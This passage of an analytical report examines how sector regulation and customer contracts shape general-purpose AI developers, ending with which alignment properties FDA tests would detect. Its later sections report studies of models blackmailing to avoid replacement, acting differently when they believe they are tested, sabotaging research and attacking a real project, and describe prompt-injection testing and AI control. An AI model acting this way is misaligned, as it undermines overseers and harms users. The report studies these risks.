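A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said that the texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the carmaker's safety management, its monitoring of cars on the road, and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough (session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This could help an authority that wants to know about a supplier's model, because the carmaker has to explain in the safety case why its tests are enough, whereas a car can pass a track test without anyone knowing how its software was developed. CLEPA, the suppliers' trade association, expects the approach to shape how companies throughout the supply chain develop their technology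 and demonstrate its safety (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

Several governments want to extend the regulation, and their proposals would put different amounts of pressure on developers. Britain has raised the idea of approving a driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lights, according to summaries on the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could then audit a supplier once for several carmakers. The British paper also mentions drawbacks, including suppliers that withhold information and doubt about who is legally responsible. The company that sold the complete driving system would become answerable to an authority, but a developer that supplied only the model inside it would still not be directly answerable.

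Japan wants to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan notes in its paper that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, and that investigators may not be able to find the cause of a crash. If that concern led to a rule, a carmaker would need information that only the model's developer has. The Netherlands has instead suggested an audited management system for AI that would cover data, model development and changes. Carmakers could then avoid a new approval for every model update, and would have less reason to press a developer for a fixed version. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

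### Federal rules in the United States

The global technical regulation does not bind US carmakers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to begin its own process for adopting the text, and that a country may later report that it cannot adopt it.

NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, which will be voluntary, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety management and safety cases. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's study of how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and gear selectors, and the agency has started to adapt some of them. It has also asked for permission to keep collecting reports of incidents involving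 automated driving and driver assistance, with fewer requirements than before. An American carmaker asking a developer for training records could not cite any of this as a rule requiring carmakers to have them.

### From Alibaba to the carmaker

Nvidia's Alpamayo is a family of driving models that anyone can download. It illustrates a case in which a carmaker has no contract with the company that trained the original model. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the main parts. A vision encoder turns camera images into a form that a language model can process, a language decoder writes out reasoning about the scene, and an action decoder produces the car's path. The model also receives a written instruction that it is a driving assistant, much as a rented chatbot receives instructions in a symptom checker.

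According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia built its Alpamayo driving model on Cosmos-Reason, its model that reasons about images of the physical world. Nvidia's model card for the 7-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason1 lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as the base model. Alpamayo is therefore very probably derived from a Qwen model, although which one depends on the version of Cosmos-Reason it uses.

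In a test of questions about driving scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports 62.2% correct answers for Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 66.2% for Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason. If Nvidia started from that Qwen model, Cosmos-Reason inherited much of this ability from Alibaba's training, and Nvidia's further training added four percentage points.

The carmaker can demand a lot from Nvidia, which wants to sell it chips and driving software. The two can sign a development interface agreement, and Nvidia can write a safety manual. But the carmaker can't demand anything from Alibaba, which released the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL under Apache 2.0. This open-source licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model but provides no warranty. The EU's AI Act doesn't help the carmaker much either, because it exempts smaller open models from the duty to document them for customers. By a rough estimate,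 Alibaba trained this model with about 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the amount at which the exemption would end.

The carmaker can freeze the file it has downloaded, as an aircraft maker could, but it still can't find out which images Alibaba used.

If engineers discover that the driving model misreads temporary signs at roadworks because of a fault in Qwen, the Alibaba model it is built on, Nvidia or the carmaker can retrain its own copy. The fault will remain in Qwen and in every other product built on it unless Alibaba hears about the problem and decides to fix it. The carmaker cannot press Alibaba for a fix by refusing an update or withholding payment.

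An approval authority might object that nobody in the supply chain can account for the original training. The EU's rule on suppliers suggests contracts and "clear interfaces", which are possible only if the supplier deals with the carmaker. An authority would more likely accept evidence from Nvidia about the finished system, especially if other software limits what the model can do. Nvidia's own system for cars runs a conventional driving program alongside the AI model for this reason, much as UpDoc used a fixed algorithm to control insulin. The carmaker can also sell the system as driver assistance. Under the UN rules for that category (available on EUR-Lex), drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control", so the carmaker has less to prove about the model.

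The US rule most likely to make a carmaker trace its model back to Alibaba concerns national security. In January 2025 the Commerce Department barred automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027 vehicles. The rule exempts some older software, and most open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own products without sharing the result. The open-source exemption refers to human-readable source code, so a file of numerical weights may not qualify. A carmaker in doubt would probably look for a driving model that isn't built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the rule would not lead to improvements in Qwen.

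### Assistants in the cabin

Drivers are more likely to encounter a general-purpose model as a voice assistant. Volkswagen began offering ChatGPT in its cars in 2024 through the supplier Cerence, and Tesla added Grok in 2025. These carmakers, or their suppliers, have contracts with the developers but little reason to ask them for safety evidence. The UN's new framework covers the driving task, and AUTOCRYPT notes that even choosing a destination and planning the route fall outside it. Regulation 155 still applies, because a hacker could get into the car's systems through a connected assistant.

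An in-car assistant can be dangerous even if it doesn't control the brakes. If a red warning light comes on and the driver asks whether he can still drive home, the assistant might wrongly tell him that he can. No approval authority would have tested that answer. A careful carmaker would program the assistant to read out the owner's manual whenever someone asks about a warning light, and would let it control only things like the heating. The carmaker can take both precautions without involving the model's developer.

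NHTSA's recall power is broader than type approval here because it covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. After a crash, the agency could press the carmaker for a recall, and the carmaker could respond by sending every car a new instruction for the assistant overnight. The model's developer would have a reason to retrain it only if carmakers could not fix the fault with an instruction and the same fault appeared in many brands, as happened with Takata's airbag inflators.

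## What model developers have changed for regulated customers

Developers publish their standard contracts, retirement dates for old models and many of their test results, but individually negotiated contracts stay private. Outsiders can therefore check only part of how developers have responded to hospitals, banks and carmakers.

### Health privacy agreements

Model developers' clearest response to a sector rule has been to sign contracts about patient data. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may give identifiable patient records to a technology supplier only if the supplier signs a "business associate agreement". The supplier promises to protect the records, use them only for agreed purposes, report breaches, and open its relevant files to the US health department. OpenAI and Anthropic sign these agreements, as do Google, Amazon and Microsoft for their clouds.

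Developers offer the agreements only with certain products. A supplier review by Efros reports that OpenAI's agreement covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, but not the consumer plans. Compound's *Claude data processing agreement Article 28 GDPR review for Germany* describes Anthropic's agreement as an add-on to Claude Enterprise that is unavailable on the cheaper Team plan. In its plugin terms, OpenAI forbids outside apps from handling protected health information.

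These agreements clearly pass the test for spillover, since only a customer under HIPAA would ask for them. HIPAA also binds a developer directly once it handles a hospital's records, but only because the hospital became a customer. The agreements cover who can see a patient's words and what the developer may do with them. A developer would not break the agreement if its model gave the patient dangerous advice, as long as the developer kept the conversation confidential.

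### Inspection, warranties and indemnities

OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* lets a customer audit the company at most once a year, and only when the audit is necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles the customer's data as agreed. The audit must disrupt OpenAI's business as little as possible. Where data protection law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead.

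General data protection law, which applies to every industry, explains these terms better than any sector rule does. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lets the company amend the addendum on reasonable notice when changes in that law require it.

An EU bank that uses a model for a critical function needs more than the standard addendum, because DORA requires unrestricted rights of inspection. FF News names BBVA, a Spanish bank, among the financial firms using AI, and reports that Revolut works directly with OpenAI on tackling financial crime and on customer support. An EU bank that treats such work as critical would need stronger contract terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has accepted such terms from some banks or those banks have kept its models out of the functions they classify as critical.

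Cloud platforms had banking terms before they began to resell models, so a bank that rents Claude through Amazon can start from Amazon's banking terms. The developer may also have a contract with the same customer. Anthropic (2024) required customers who used Claude on Google's cloud to accept Anthropic's terms. Under Schnurr's reading of the EU's AI Act, such a direct contract would strengthen a device maker's claim to information. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also name an Irish company as the contracting party for customers in the European Economic Area, which gives European courts and supervisors a company within their jurisdiction.

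Even with these changes, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate and limit liability to roughly what the customer paid over a year. An older version of OpenAI's terms for US government buyers makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Suppose the maker of a symptom checker pays a developer $200,000 a year and then faces a $5 million claim over a missed heart attack. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the maker could usually recover no more than $200,000 from the developer, even if it proved that the developer was at fault.

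Developers offer indemnities, which are promises to pay if someone else sues the customer, but these mainly cover intellectual property. Google Cloud's covered services include generally available (not preview) versions of Gemini and a conversational navigation feature for cars. A carmaker would be protected if the feature's words infringed someone's copyright, but not if its directions contributed to a crash. Publishers and software companies worry about copyright as much as carmakers do, so this protection can be explained without sector rules.

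A buyer that cannot accept the standard terms can sometimes get different ones. US government agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft have their own version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Agencies must follow federal procurement law, and they are large buyers, so a developer has good reason to rewrite a contract for them once. Hospitals and banks would probably need to agree on common terms to get their own version.

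### Usage policies that hand review to the customer

Developers put duties on downstream companies through their usage policies. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises usage policies, Google requires human supervision when a customer automates decisions that affect people's rights in employment, health care, finance or law. Since October 2025, OpenAI has barred tailored medical or legal advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review certain health and financial advice before it reaches a consumer.

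UpDoc's diabetes app fits rules like these fairly well because a doctor sets the treatment plan. A symptom checker fits them badly because it answers patients before any clinician has seen the conversation. Read literally, Anthropic's rule would prohibit this unless Anthropic agreed to an exception.

A 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* goes further and forbids customers to use the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. Medical regulation and the fear of lawsuits probably both contributed to that clause. If so, sector rules changed Google's conduct by leading it to refuse clinical customers. A medical device maker has to get access to Gemini another way or choose another model.

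### How long a version lasts

Device makers want fixed model versions and advance notice of changes, which the FDA has also asked about. Notice periods are therefore a good place to look for the influence of sector rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers request a particular model version by name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for any publicly released model. For each fully supported model, it also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire the model, usually a year after release.

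Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, has promised to keep a generally available model for at least 365 days from launch and to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring it. Google sells Gemini through a developer API and through a separate enterprise platform run by its cloud business. According to a spring 2026 Google Cloud page, the enterprise platform sets a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access a month before that date.

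| Service | Notice before retirement | What then happens to a request for the old version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | At least 6 months for generally available models | It fails |
| Anthropic, API | At least 60 days | It fails |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | At least 60 days | It fails |
| Google Cloud, enterprise platform | Date announced after the next stable version is out | It typically fails |
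| Google, developer API | Between none and 29 days for several models in autumn 2026 | Often another model answers it |

Anthropic now gives customers less notice before retiring a model, while its sales to businesses have grown. It gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 in 2025 and 189 days for Claude Opus 3. It has announced six rounds of retirements since December 2025, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this causes trouble for researchers and for users who value a specific model, and that it poses risks to safety and model welfare. It does not mention customers who need a regulator's approval.

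OpenAI has not always given customers six months' notice before retiring a model. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December. But on 14 October, it gave customers only three months, until 14 January 2027, to stop using the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice periods when safety or compliance requires them, but it does not state in its list of model retirements whether that was the reason.

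OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it inside their own customised assistants until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026). Any company with a suitable subscription got this extension, whether or not it had a regulator. OpenAI had also given consumers more time earlier, bringing GPT-4o back after some subscribers asked for longer with it and praised it for creative work.

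Unregulated businesses want stable versions too. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer explained that its system used the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes were a serious risk. The customer wanted time to verify the successor. The request resembles one from a device maker, but the customer didn't mention a regulator.

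### Whether the notice is long enough to re-test

Suppose a device maker needs 30 days to test a replacement model and write up the results, and the change requires a new 510(k). If the FDA meets its 90-day review target and asks no questions, the whole process takes 120 days.

| Retirement | Notice | Margin against 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI | 183 days | 63 days to spare |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 92 days | 28 days short |
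| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | 60 days | 60 days short |

The maker can take up to 180 days to answer any questions, so even six months' notice may not be enough.

A careful maker would start before the developer gives notice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, on 22 September 2026, 122 days before Opus 4.5's retirement date. If testing and clearing a change takes four months, or about 120 days, a maker that began on release day could have finished with two days to spare. The recommended replacement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only 63 days before the old model was retired, so the maker would have had to move to Claude Sonnet 5, which had been available since June. Recent Claude models have lasted about 14 months, so a maker that needs four months for each change spends more than a quarter of a version's life preparing to replace it.

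Many changes will not need a new FDA application. If the FDA accepts a plan for future changes, or lets the maker document its tests internally, 30 days is enough, so Anthropic's notice is adequate. A bank can switch versions without a regulator's permission, but its own reviewers have to approve the change. If testing took six weeks and approval two more, a bank using Claude would have four days of the notice period left.

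OpenAI tells customers that they may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model after its shutdown date. This would be a concession to an individual customer, available to anyone who can pay enough. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude, as does Google where it manages the service itself. A device maker could therefore gain or lose months of access depending on the platform it chooses.

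Companies that have fine-tuned an OpenAI model face a harder deadline. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 stop working on 14 January 2027, along with the original. From 6 January, customers can no longer create new fine-tuned models through OpenAI's self-service platform. A device maker then has to reproduce the same behaviour by giving a standard model instructions, or switch to another provider. Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on its enterprise platform in November 2026.

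### A new model under an old name

Google's developer API creates a different problem, because Google can switch customers to another model without any change to their code. On 8 October 2026, 56 days after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A device maker that had specified Gemini 3.7 Flash would have had patients talking to Gemini 3.8 Flash that day.

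Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, records two more cases. On 2 November Google announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. In September it had told customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. Google also gave customers 14 days' notice that requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on 13 October as its most capable model, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Carbon may spend longer thinking about complex tasks.

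For a shopping assistant, silently replacing a retired model is probably better than returning an error, but for a symptom checker it may not be. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the app's maker notices within minutes and can show patients an emergency number in the meantime. If the model is silently replaced, the app keeps answering, and nobody knows whether the new model recognises a heart attack as reliably as the old one did.

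Google offers more stability to customers who buy through its cloud. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model for one service on 16 November, more than a month after the rerouting on the developer API. Since 30 October, customers of that platform have also been able to log which model handled each request, without storing what anyone wrote. A bank could use the log to show an examiner which version answered a borrower. Google sells both features to businesses in general.

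### Products for hospitals, banks and security teams

Anthropic launched a financial services product in July 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare. All three are sector editions built around shared models. The health editions add privacy terms and access to medical sources such as coverage rules or diagnosis codes, and the financial one connects Claude to market data. The privacy terms are there because of sector law, but most of the other features help staff work faster, and a developer would sell those to any profession.

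Google has gone further with MedGemma, a family of open models released in May 2025 that it gave additional training on medical text and images. A device maker can download the model and keep using it even if Google retires it, and Google names many of the medical datasets it used. Google calls MedGemma a starting point for developers and does not attribute it to a regulator's request. It has also researched medical AI for years, so its own aims and its wish to attract developers explain MedGemma at least as well as device law does.

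Developers have made some of their most distinctive editions for computer security. Google Cloud describes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a version with its own post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data. Google sells it only to approved customers. Anthropic lets verified organisations use some standard Claude models with certain restrictions lifted. Both companies limit how ordinary customers can use their models for security work because criminals could use the same skills, but those limits also hinder people who defend networks.

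Developers made these editions without a sector regulator having to ask, but they are relevant to what a regulator could get. Post-training a model costs far less than building one from scratch, so if hospitals needed it badly enough, a developer could give them a version that behaves differently without changing the shared model.

### HealthBench and the shared model

If medical customers had influenced the shared model, that influence would probably show up in its health tests. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *HealthBench* in May 2025, and OpenAI has since reported results on it for its general-purpose models.

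The test contains 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, doctors listed things that a good or bad answer might contain and gave each item between −10 and +10 points. The 262 doctors, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote more than 48,000 separate criteria. Another language model checks each answer against the list. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned, and OpenAI averages the scores over all the conversations.

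For the patient with a tight chest who asks whether the app has considered her heart medication, a doctor might give an answer 10 points for telling her to go to an emergency department, 5 for admitting that the app has no list of her medication, and −8 for claiming to have checked it. (These numbers are invented.) An answer that sends her to the emergency department and admits the gap scores all 15 points, while one that sends her there but makes the false claim scores 2, or 13%. Criteria like these can assess honesty if the doctors choose to include it.

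OpenAI's models improved quickly on the test, from 32% for GPT-4o to 60% for the later o3. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, o3 scored about 32% and GPT-5 about 46%. Any better judgement behind that gain is available to everyone who uses GPT-5, including people at home who ask it about a rash directly rather than through a hospital or device maker.

The evidence that a medical regulator caused the improvement is weak. *HealthBench* appeared 15 months before the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI. OpenAI also had a much larger reason to work on health: in January 2026 it reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of them were consumers, to whom OpenAI is directly accountable. Hospital sales were another reason, and the company used *HealthBench* to promote its health products.

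### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers could also respond to regulated customers by publishing more information for everyone. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, roughly measures how much they publish. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, of what they disclose about making a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

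Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025. It covers 13 companies. Some submitted a report on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the others.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The researchers made the indicators more demanding for the 2025 edition and scored a different set of companies, so part of the fall in scores comes from the method. Even so, there is no sign that disclosure grew in the years when banks and hospitals became important customers. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use a model after release.

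Individual companies' scores give some support to the idea that business customers encourage openness. IBM, which scored 95, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) all sell mainly to companies. But Mistral, which also sells to large European companies, including banks, scored 18. Even IBM's score is not evidence of a sector regulator's influence, because business customers in general ask about training data out of concern about copyright.

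The index would also miss some of the changes that matter most to regulated customers. For model retirement, the first edition recorded only whether a developer publishes a policy, so 189 days' notice would count the same as 60. The index also leaves out anything developers disclose only to customers. The first edition covered how a model's use divides among market sectors, but none of the ten companies disclosed this, so outsiders cannot test whether the developers that depend most on hospitals and banks publish the most.

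### The observed changes by depth

Several changes apply to every customer without altering the trained model. The table lists them under the shared model and marks them "terms only" or "documents only".

| Change | Depth | Evidence that a sector rule caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger inspection rights for an EU bank | One customer | Moderate: DORA requires them for critical functions, but the contracts are private |
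| Paid access to an OpenAI model after its shutdown date | One customer | Weak: any customer can ask |
| Health privacy agreements | Sector edition | Strong: HIPAA requires them, and other customers have no use for them |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare and Claude for Healthcare | Sector edition | Strong for the privacy terms, weak for the other features |
| Anthropic's financial services product | Sector edition | Weak: it mostly connects Claude to market data |
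| MedGemma | Sector edition | Weak: Google's research aims explain it equally well |
| Cybersecurity versions of Gemini | Sector edition | None: they answer limits that the developer set itself |
| Ban on clinical use in Google's API terms | Shared model, terms only | Moderate: medical regulation is a likely reason, along with the risk of lawsuits |
| Professional review in usage policies | Shared model, terms only | Weak to moderate: the fields match regulated ones, but the duty falls on the customer |
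| Fixed versions and notice of retirement | Shared model, terms only | Weak: all businesses want them, and Anthropic's notice has become shorter |
| Better health answers, measured by HealthBench | Shared model | Weak: consumer use is a larger and earlier reason |
| Public documentation in the Transparency Index | Shared model, documents only | None: the three developers' scores fell in 2025 |

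## Which alignment properties sector rules test and which they miss

There is little sign so far that sector rules have changed a shared model. They still could if regulators began testing for a property that only the model's developer can improve. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper has the most detailed list of tests from any sector regulator, and a few of them come close to testing alignment. The paper is not binding, so device makers don't have to run any of these tests yet.

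### The FDA's ten elements

Under the scheme the FDA is considering, a device maker would test the finished device on whichever of ten elements suit its use and risk. The table follows Innolitics's summary and adds the closest alignment-relevant property, where there is one.

| Element | What testers would probe | Closest alignment-relevant property |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates, whether it reassures people too readily, whether it sends too many or too few for care | Honesty towards someone who wants reassurance |
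| Keeping within scope | Manipulative prompts, hidden instructions, emotional pressure, gradual drift, needless refusals | Resistance to manipulation |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information, handing over to clinicians | Calibration |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | None |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, range of diagnoses considered, settling on one too early | None |
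| Quantities | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | None |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, encouraging too much trust | Honesty, in part |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations | Behaving the same across settings, in part |
| Patient groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | None |
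| Acting over several steps | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a human before irreversible actions | Accepting oversight |

Four of the elements are matters of skill, such as converting pounds to kilograms. The other six overlap with dispositions that matter outside medicine.

To test how well a symptom checker recognises emergencies, testers might have an actor play a patient with a tight chest who keeps suggesting that it's only heartburn. A model that tends to agree with people would reassure her, and the testers would record how many messages passed before it told her to get help. Because the FDA also counts needless referrals as harm, a maker couldn't pass with a model that sends everyone to hospital. The same tendency to agree could lead a model to praise a bad investment.

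Testing whether a medical app stays within its scope resembles what AI safety testers already do. A user might pretend to be a nurse to get the dose of a restricted drug, or plead with the app after it refuses. A letter the patient uploads might contain a hidden instruction to ignore the app's rules, an attack known as prompt injection. Or a conversation might begin with a child's fever and drift over thirty messages into psychiatric advice that the maker never meant the app to give. The app fails if it goes beyond its scope or refuses questions it should answer.

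A pass would show that the device withstood the attacks the testers tried. But the device maker sets the scope, so the test measures how well the device stays within the maker's limits, even if those limits are bad. For example, a model that obeyed an instruction never to discuss side effects would also be within scope.

The uncertainty element comes closest to something alignment researchers measure, which is calibration. A device is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the app tells 1,000 patients that it is 90% sure their rash is harmless. If 900 of the rashes are harmless, the app is calibrated at that level. If only 700 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

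An app can be well calibrated and still fail to tell harmless rashes from serious ones. If 70% of all rashes are harmless, an app that gives every patient a 70% chance of having a harmless rash is perfectly calibrated. Testers therefore need a score that also rewards telling cases apart, such as the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the rash is harmless and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. The app that always answers 70% scores 0.21. Another app might answer 95% for 600 patients, of whom 570 have harmless rashes, and 32.5% for the other 400, of whom 130 do. That app is just as well calibrated but scores 0.12.

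The last element covers agents. Suppose an agent renews prescriptions by looking up the patient's latest kidney test, calculating the dose and sending an order to the pharmacy. Testers could make the laboratory system return an error to see whether the agent notices or invents a result, and check whether it waits for a doctor before sending the order. Both tests bear directly on alignment, because an agent that invents a result misleads people about its own work, and one that sends the order without approval escapes oversight. But a sensible maker would have the pharmacy software reject any order without a doctor's signature. The device would then pass even if the agent tried to send an unsigned order, because the attempt would do no harm, unless the testers counted attempts.

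Communication and consistency tests assess alignment less directly. Testers would look for coercive language and wording that makes people trust the device too much. They would also repeat a question, rephrase it or put it at the end of a long conversation. This could expose a model whose advice depends on phrasing, but it would not show whether the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

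Covington points out that the FDA describes several methods without saying how much scrutiny devices at each risk level would get, so it is unclear which devices would face which tests.

### What a pass would show

A pass applies to the whole device, and the law firm WSGR notes that the FDA may sometimes judge the person and the AI as a team. The next table reflects this for six alignment-relevant properties and for resistance to manipulation. Simulated attacks under the EU's financial resilience law (DORA) also measure resistance to manipulation.

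| Property | Does a sector test cover it? | Configuration | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | In part, through the FDA elements on reassurance, false confidence, wording and tool errors | Finished device, on health questions | It seldom misled patients in the test conversations |
| Calibration | Yes, in the FDA's uncertainty element | Finished device, with any correction the maker has added | Its stated confidence matched the outcomes in those cases |
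| Resisting manipulation | Yes, in the FDA's scope element and DORA's simulated attacks | Finished device, or a bank's live systems | The known attacks failed |
| Accepting correction | In part, through the FDA's human checkpoints | Agent with its permissions and approval steps | It stopped where it had to, by disposition or because software blocked it |
| Pursuing hidden aims | No | None | Not applicable |
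| Gaming a test | Indirectly, through private questions, independent markers and penalties for excess caution | The test procedure | Some easy ways to cheat were closed |
| Acting differently when observed | Not directly, but trials on live cases could give a hint | Finished device, on real inputs | It did about as well in practice as on the benchmark |

To look for hidden aims, testers have to give a model both an aim and an opportunity to pursue it. In the simulations in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models worked as agents inside fictional companies, and some used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Testers of a symptom checker would have no reason to write such a scenario, because the app has no access to email and no one to blackmail.

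The same experiments show why it matters whether a model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

The FDA's scheme includes a method, shadow deployment, that makers could adapt to look for this. After benchmarking, a maker would confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. According to Innolitics, the options range from running the device on past patients' data to a prospective study. In shadow deployment, one of these options, the device works on live cases but the people giving care don't see its answers. Because the inputs are real, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

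Suppose a device catches 98% of emergencies on the benchmark and 93% in shadow deployment. The model's answers may be less careful when the patients are real, but real patients also describe their symptoms less clearly than test writers do. To separate these causes, the maker could rerun the shadow cases with obvious signs of a test added, such as question numbers and a marking scheme. The patients' words would be the same, so a better score would suggest that the model behaves differently when it is being tested. None of the ten elements includes this comparison. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment gives reliable enough evidence, and the FDA could include the comparison in those examples.

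Training can also inflate a model's score on a test whose questions it hasn't seen. If markers give points for admitting uncertainty, training could teach the model to add "I may be wrong" to every answer. The risk grows when another language model does the marking. Innolitics suggests having people mark 1,000 reports out of 10,000 and training a language model to judge the rest. This saves a lot of money, but any flaw in the automatic marker then skews 9,000 results in the same direction. Innolitics also proposes that people audit the marker and a second model check it, which should catch crude tricks.

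Tests made up of questions may also miss a model that gives the right answer but does not act on it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed one of its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. It found that the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately, but telling the model that the target was real did not lower its attack rate.

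### One product in one use

A sector regulator's verdict applies to a particular configuration of a model. Two companies could build symptom checkers on the same model, and one might pass the scope test while the other failed because its instructions were vague. The model's developer would learn little about the model from either result.

The name an app maker gives its assistant can affect how the underlying model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model partly dropped the character that its safety training had given it. App makers routinely rename the models they use, so the FDA has good reason to test the finished device. But a good result under one name is weak evidence about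 how the model behaves under another.

A pass on the narrower, task-by-task tests that the Chamber prefers would tell other users of the model even less.

### Containing a bad disposition

A device maker can often correct a fault in its device without removing it from the model. For example, the overconfident app was 90% sure about rashes but right 70% of the time. Its maker could add a table that changes the model's "90%" to "70%" before the patient sees it. The device would then be calibrated for those cases, but the model would still output 90% for its other users.

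A doctor who checks the model's answers can do the same job as the table. Suppose the model gives a confident wrong answer in 4% of cases and the doctor catches nine out of ten. Together they make an error in 0.4% of cases, which would meet a 1% limit. A person who asks the same model at home still gets a confident wrong answer 4% of the time. According to Hall Render, the FDA is also asking whether automated "supervisory agents" could help monitor devices after sale. A second model that blocked bad answers would protect patients without changing the first.

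Containment is a respectable approach to AI safety. Researchers who work on "AI control" look for ways to use a model safely even if it has bad aims, and the doctor's signature on the prescription order is a simple example. But containment protects only the people covered by the safeguard, and it removes the maker's reason to ask the developer for a better model. A maker will usually choose containment anyway, because it can build a filter in days and control the filter itself.

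Containment works badly for a model that takes less care when unobserved, so this problem would put the most pressure on the developer if the regulator's tests could detect it.

### Harm outside the sector

A medical regulator has no authority over whether a model flatters investors or helps students cheat. Even in a hospital, Hall Render notes, agents for care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach may fall outside the FDA's powers. A hospital could use one model both to advise patients and to write up their notes, and the FDA might test only the advice. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether each function is legally a device before it assesses any risk, which would keep this limit on its testing firmly in place.

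The mandate also affects which improvements a regulator can justify. Suppose testing whether a model behaves the same when unobserved would cost device makers $20 million a year but would prevent $5 million of harm to patients and $100 million of harm to the model's other users. The test would be well worth its cost, but an FDA official who could count only the harm to patients would have to reject it.

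### Whether training for the tests would help everyone

If a regulator did test for an alignment-relevant property, a developer might train its shared model to pass. Kutasov and colleagues studied a close equivalent at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and the researchers tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to. They measured the results with three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without further training, it misbehaved in 22% of runs.

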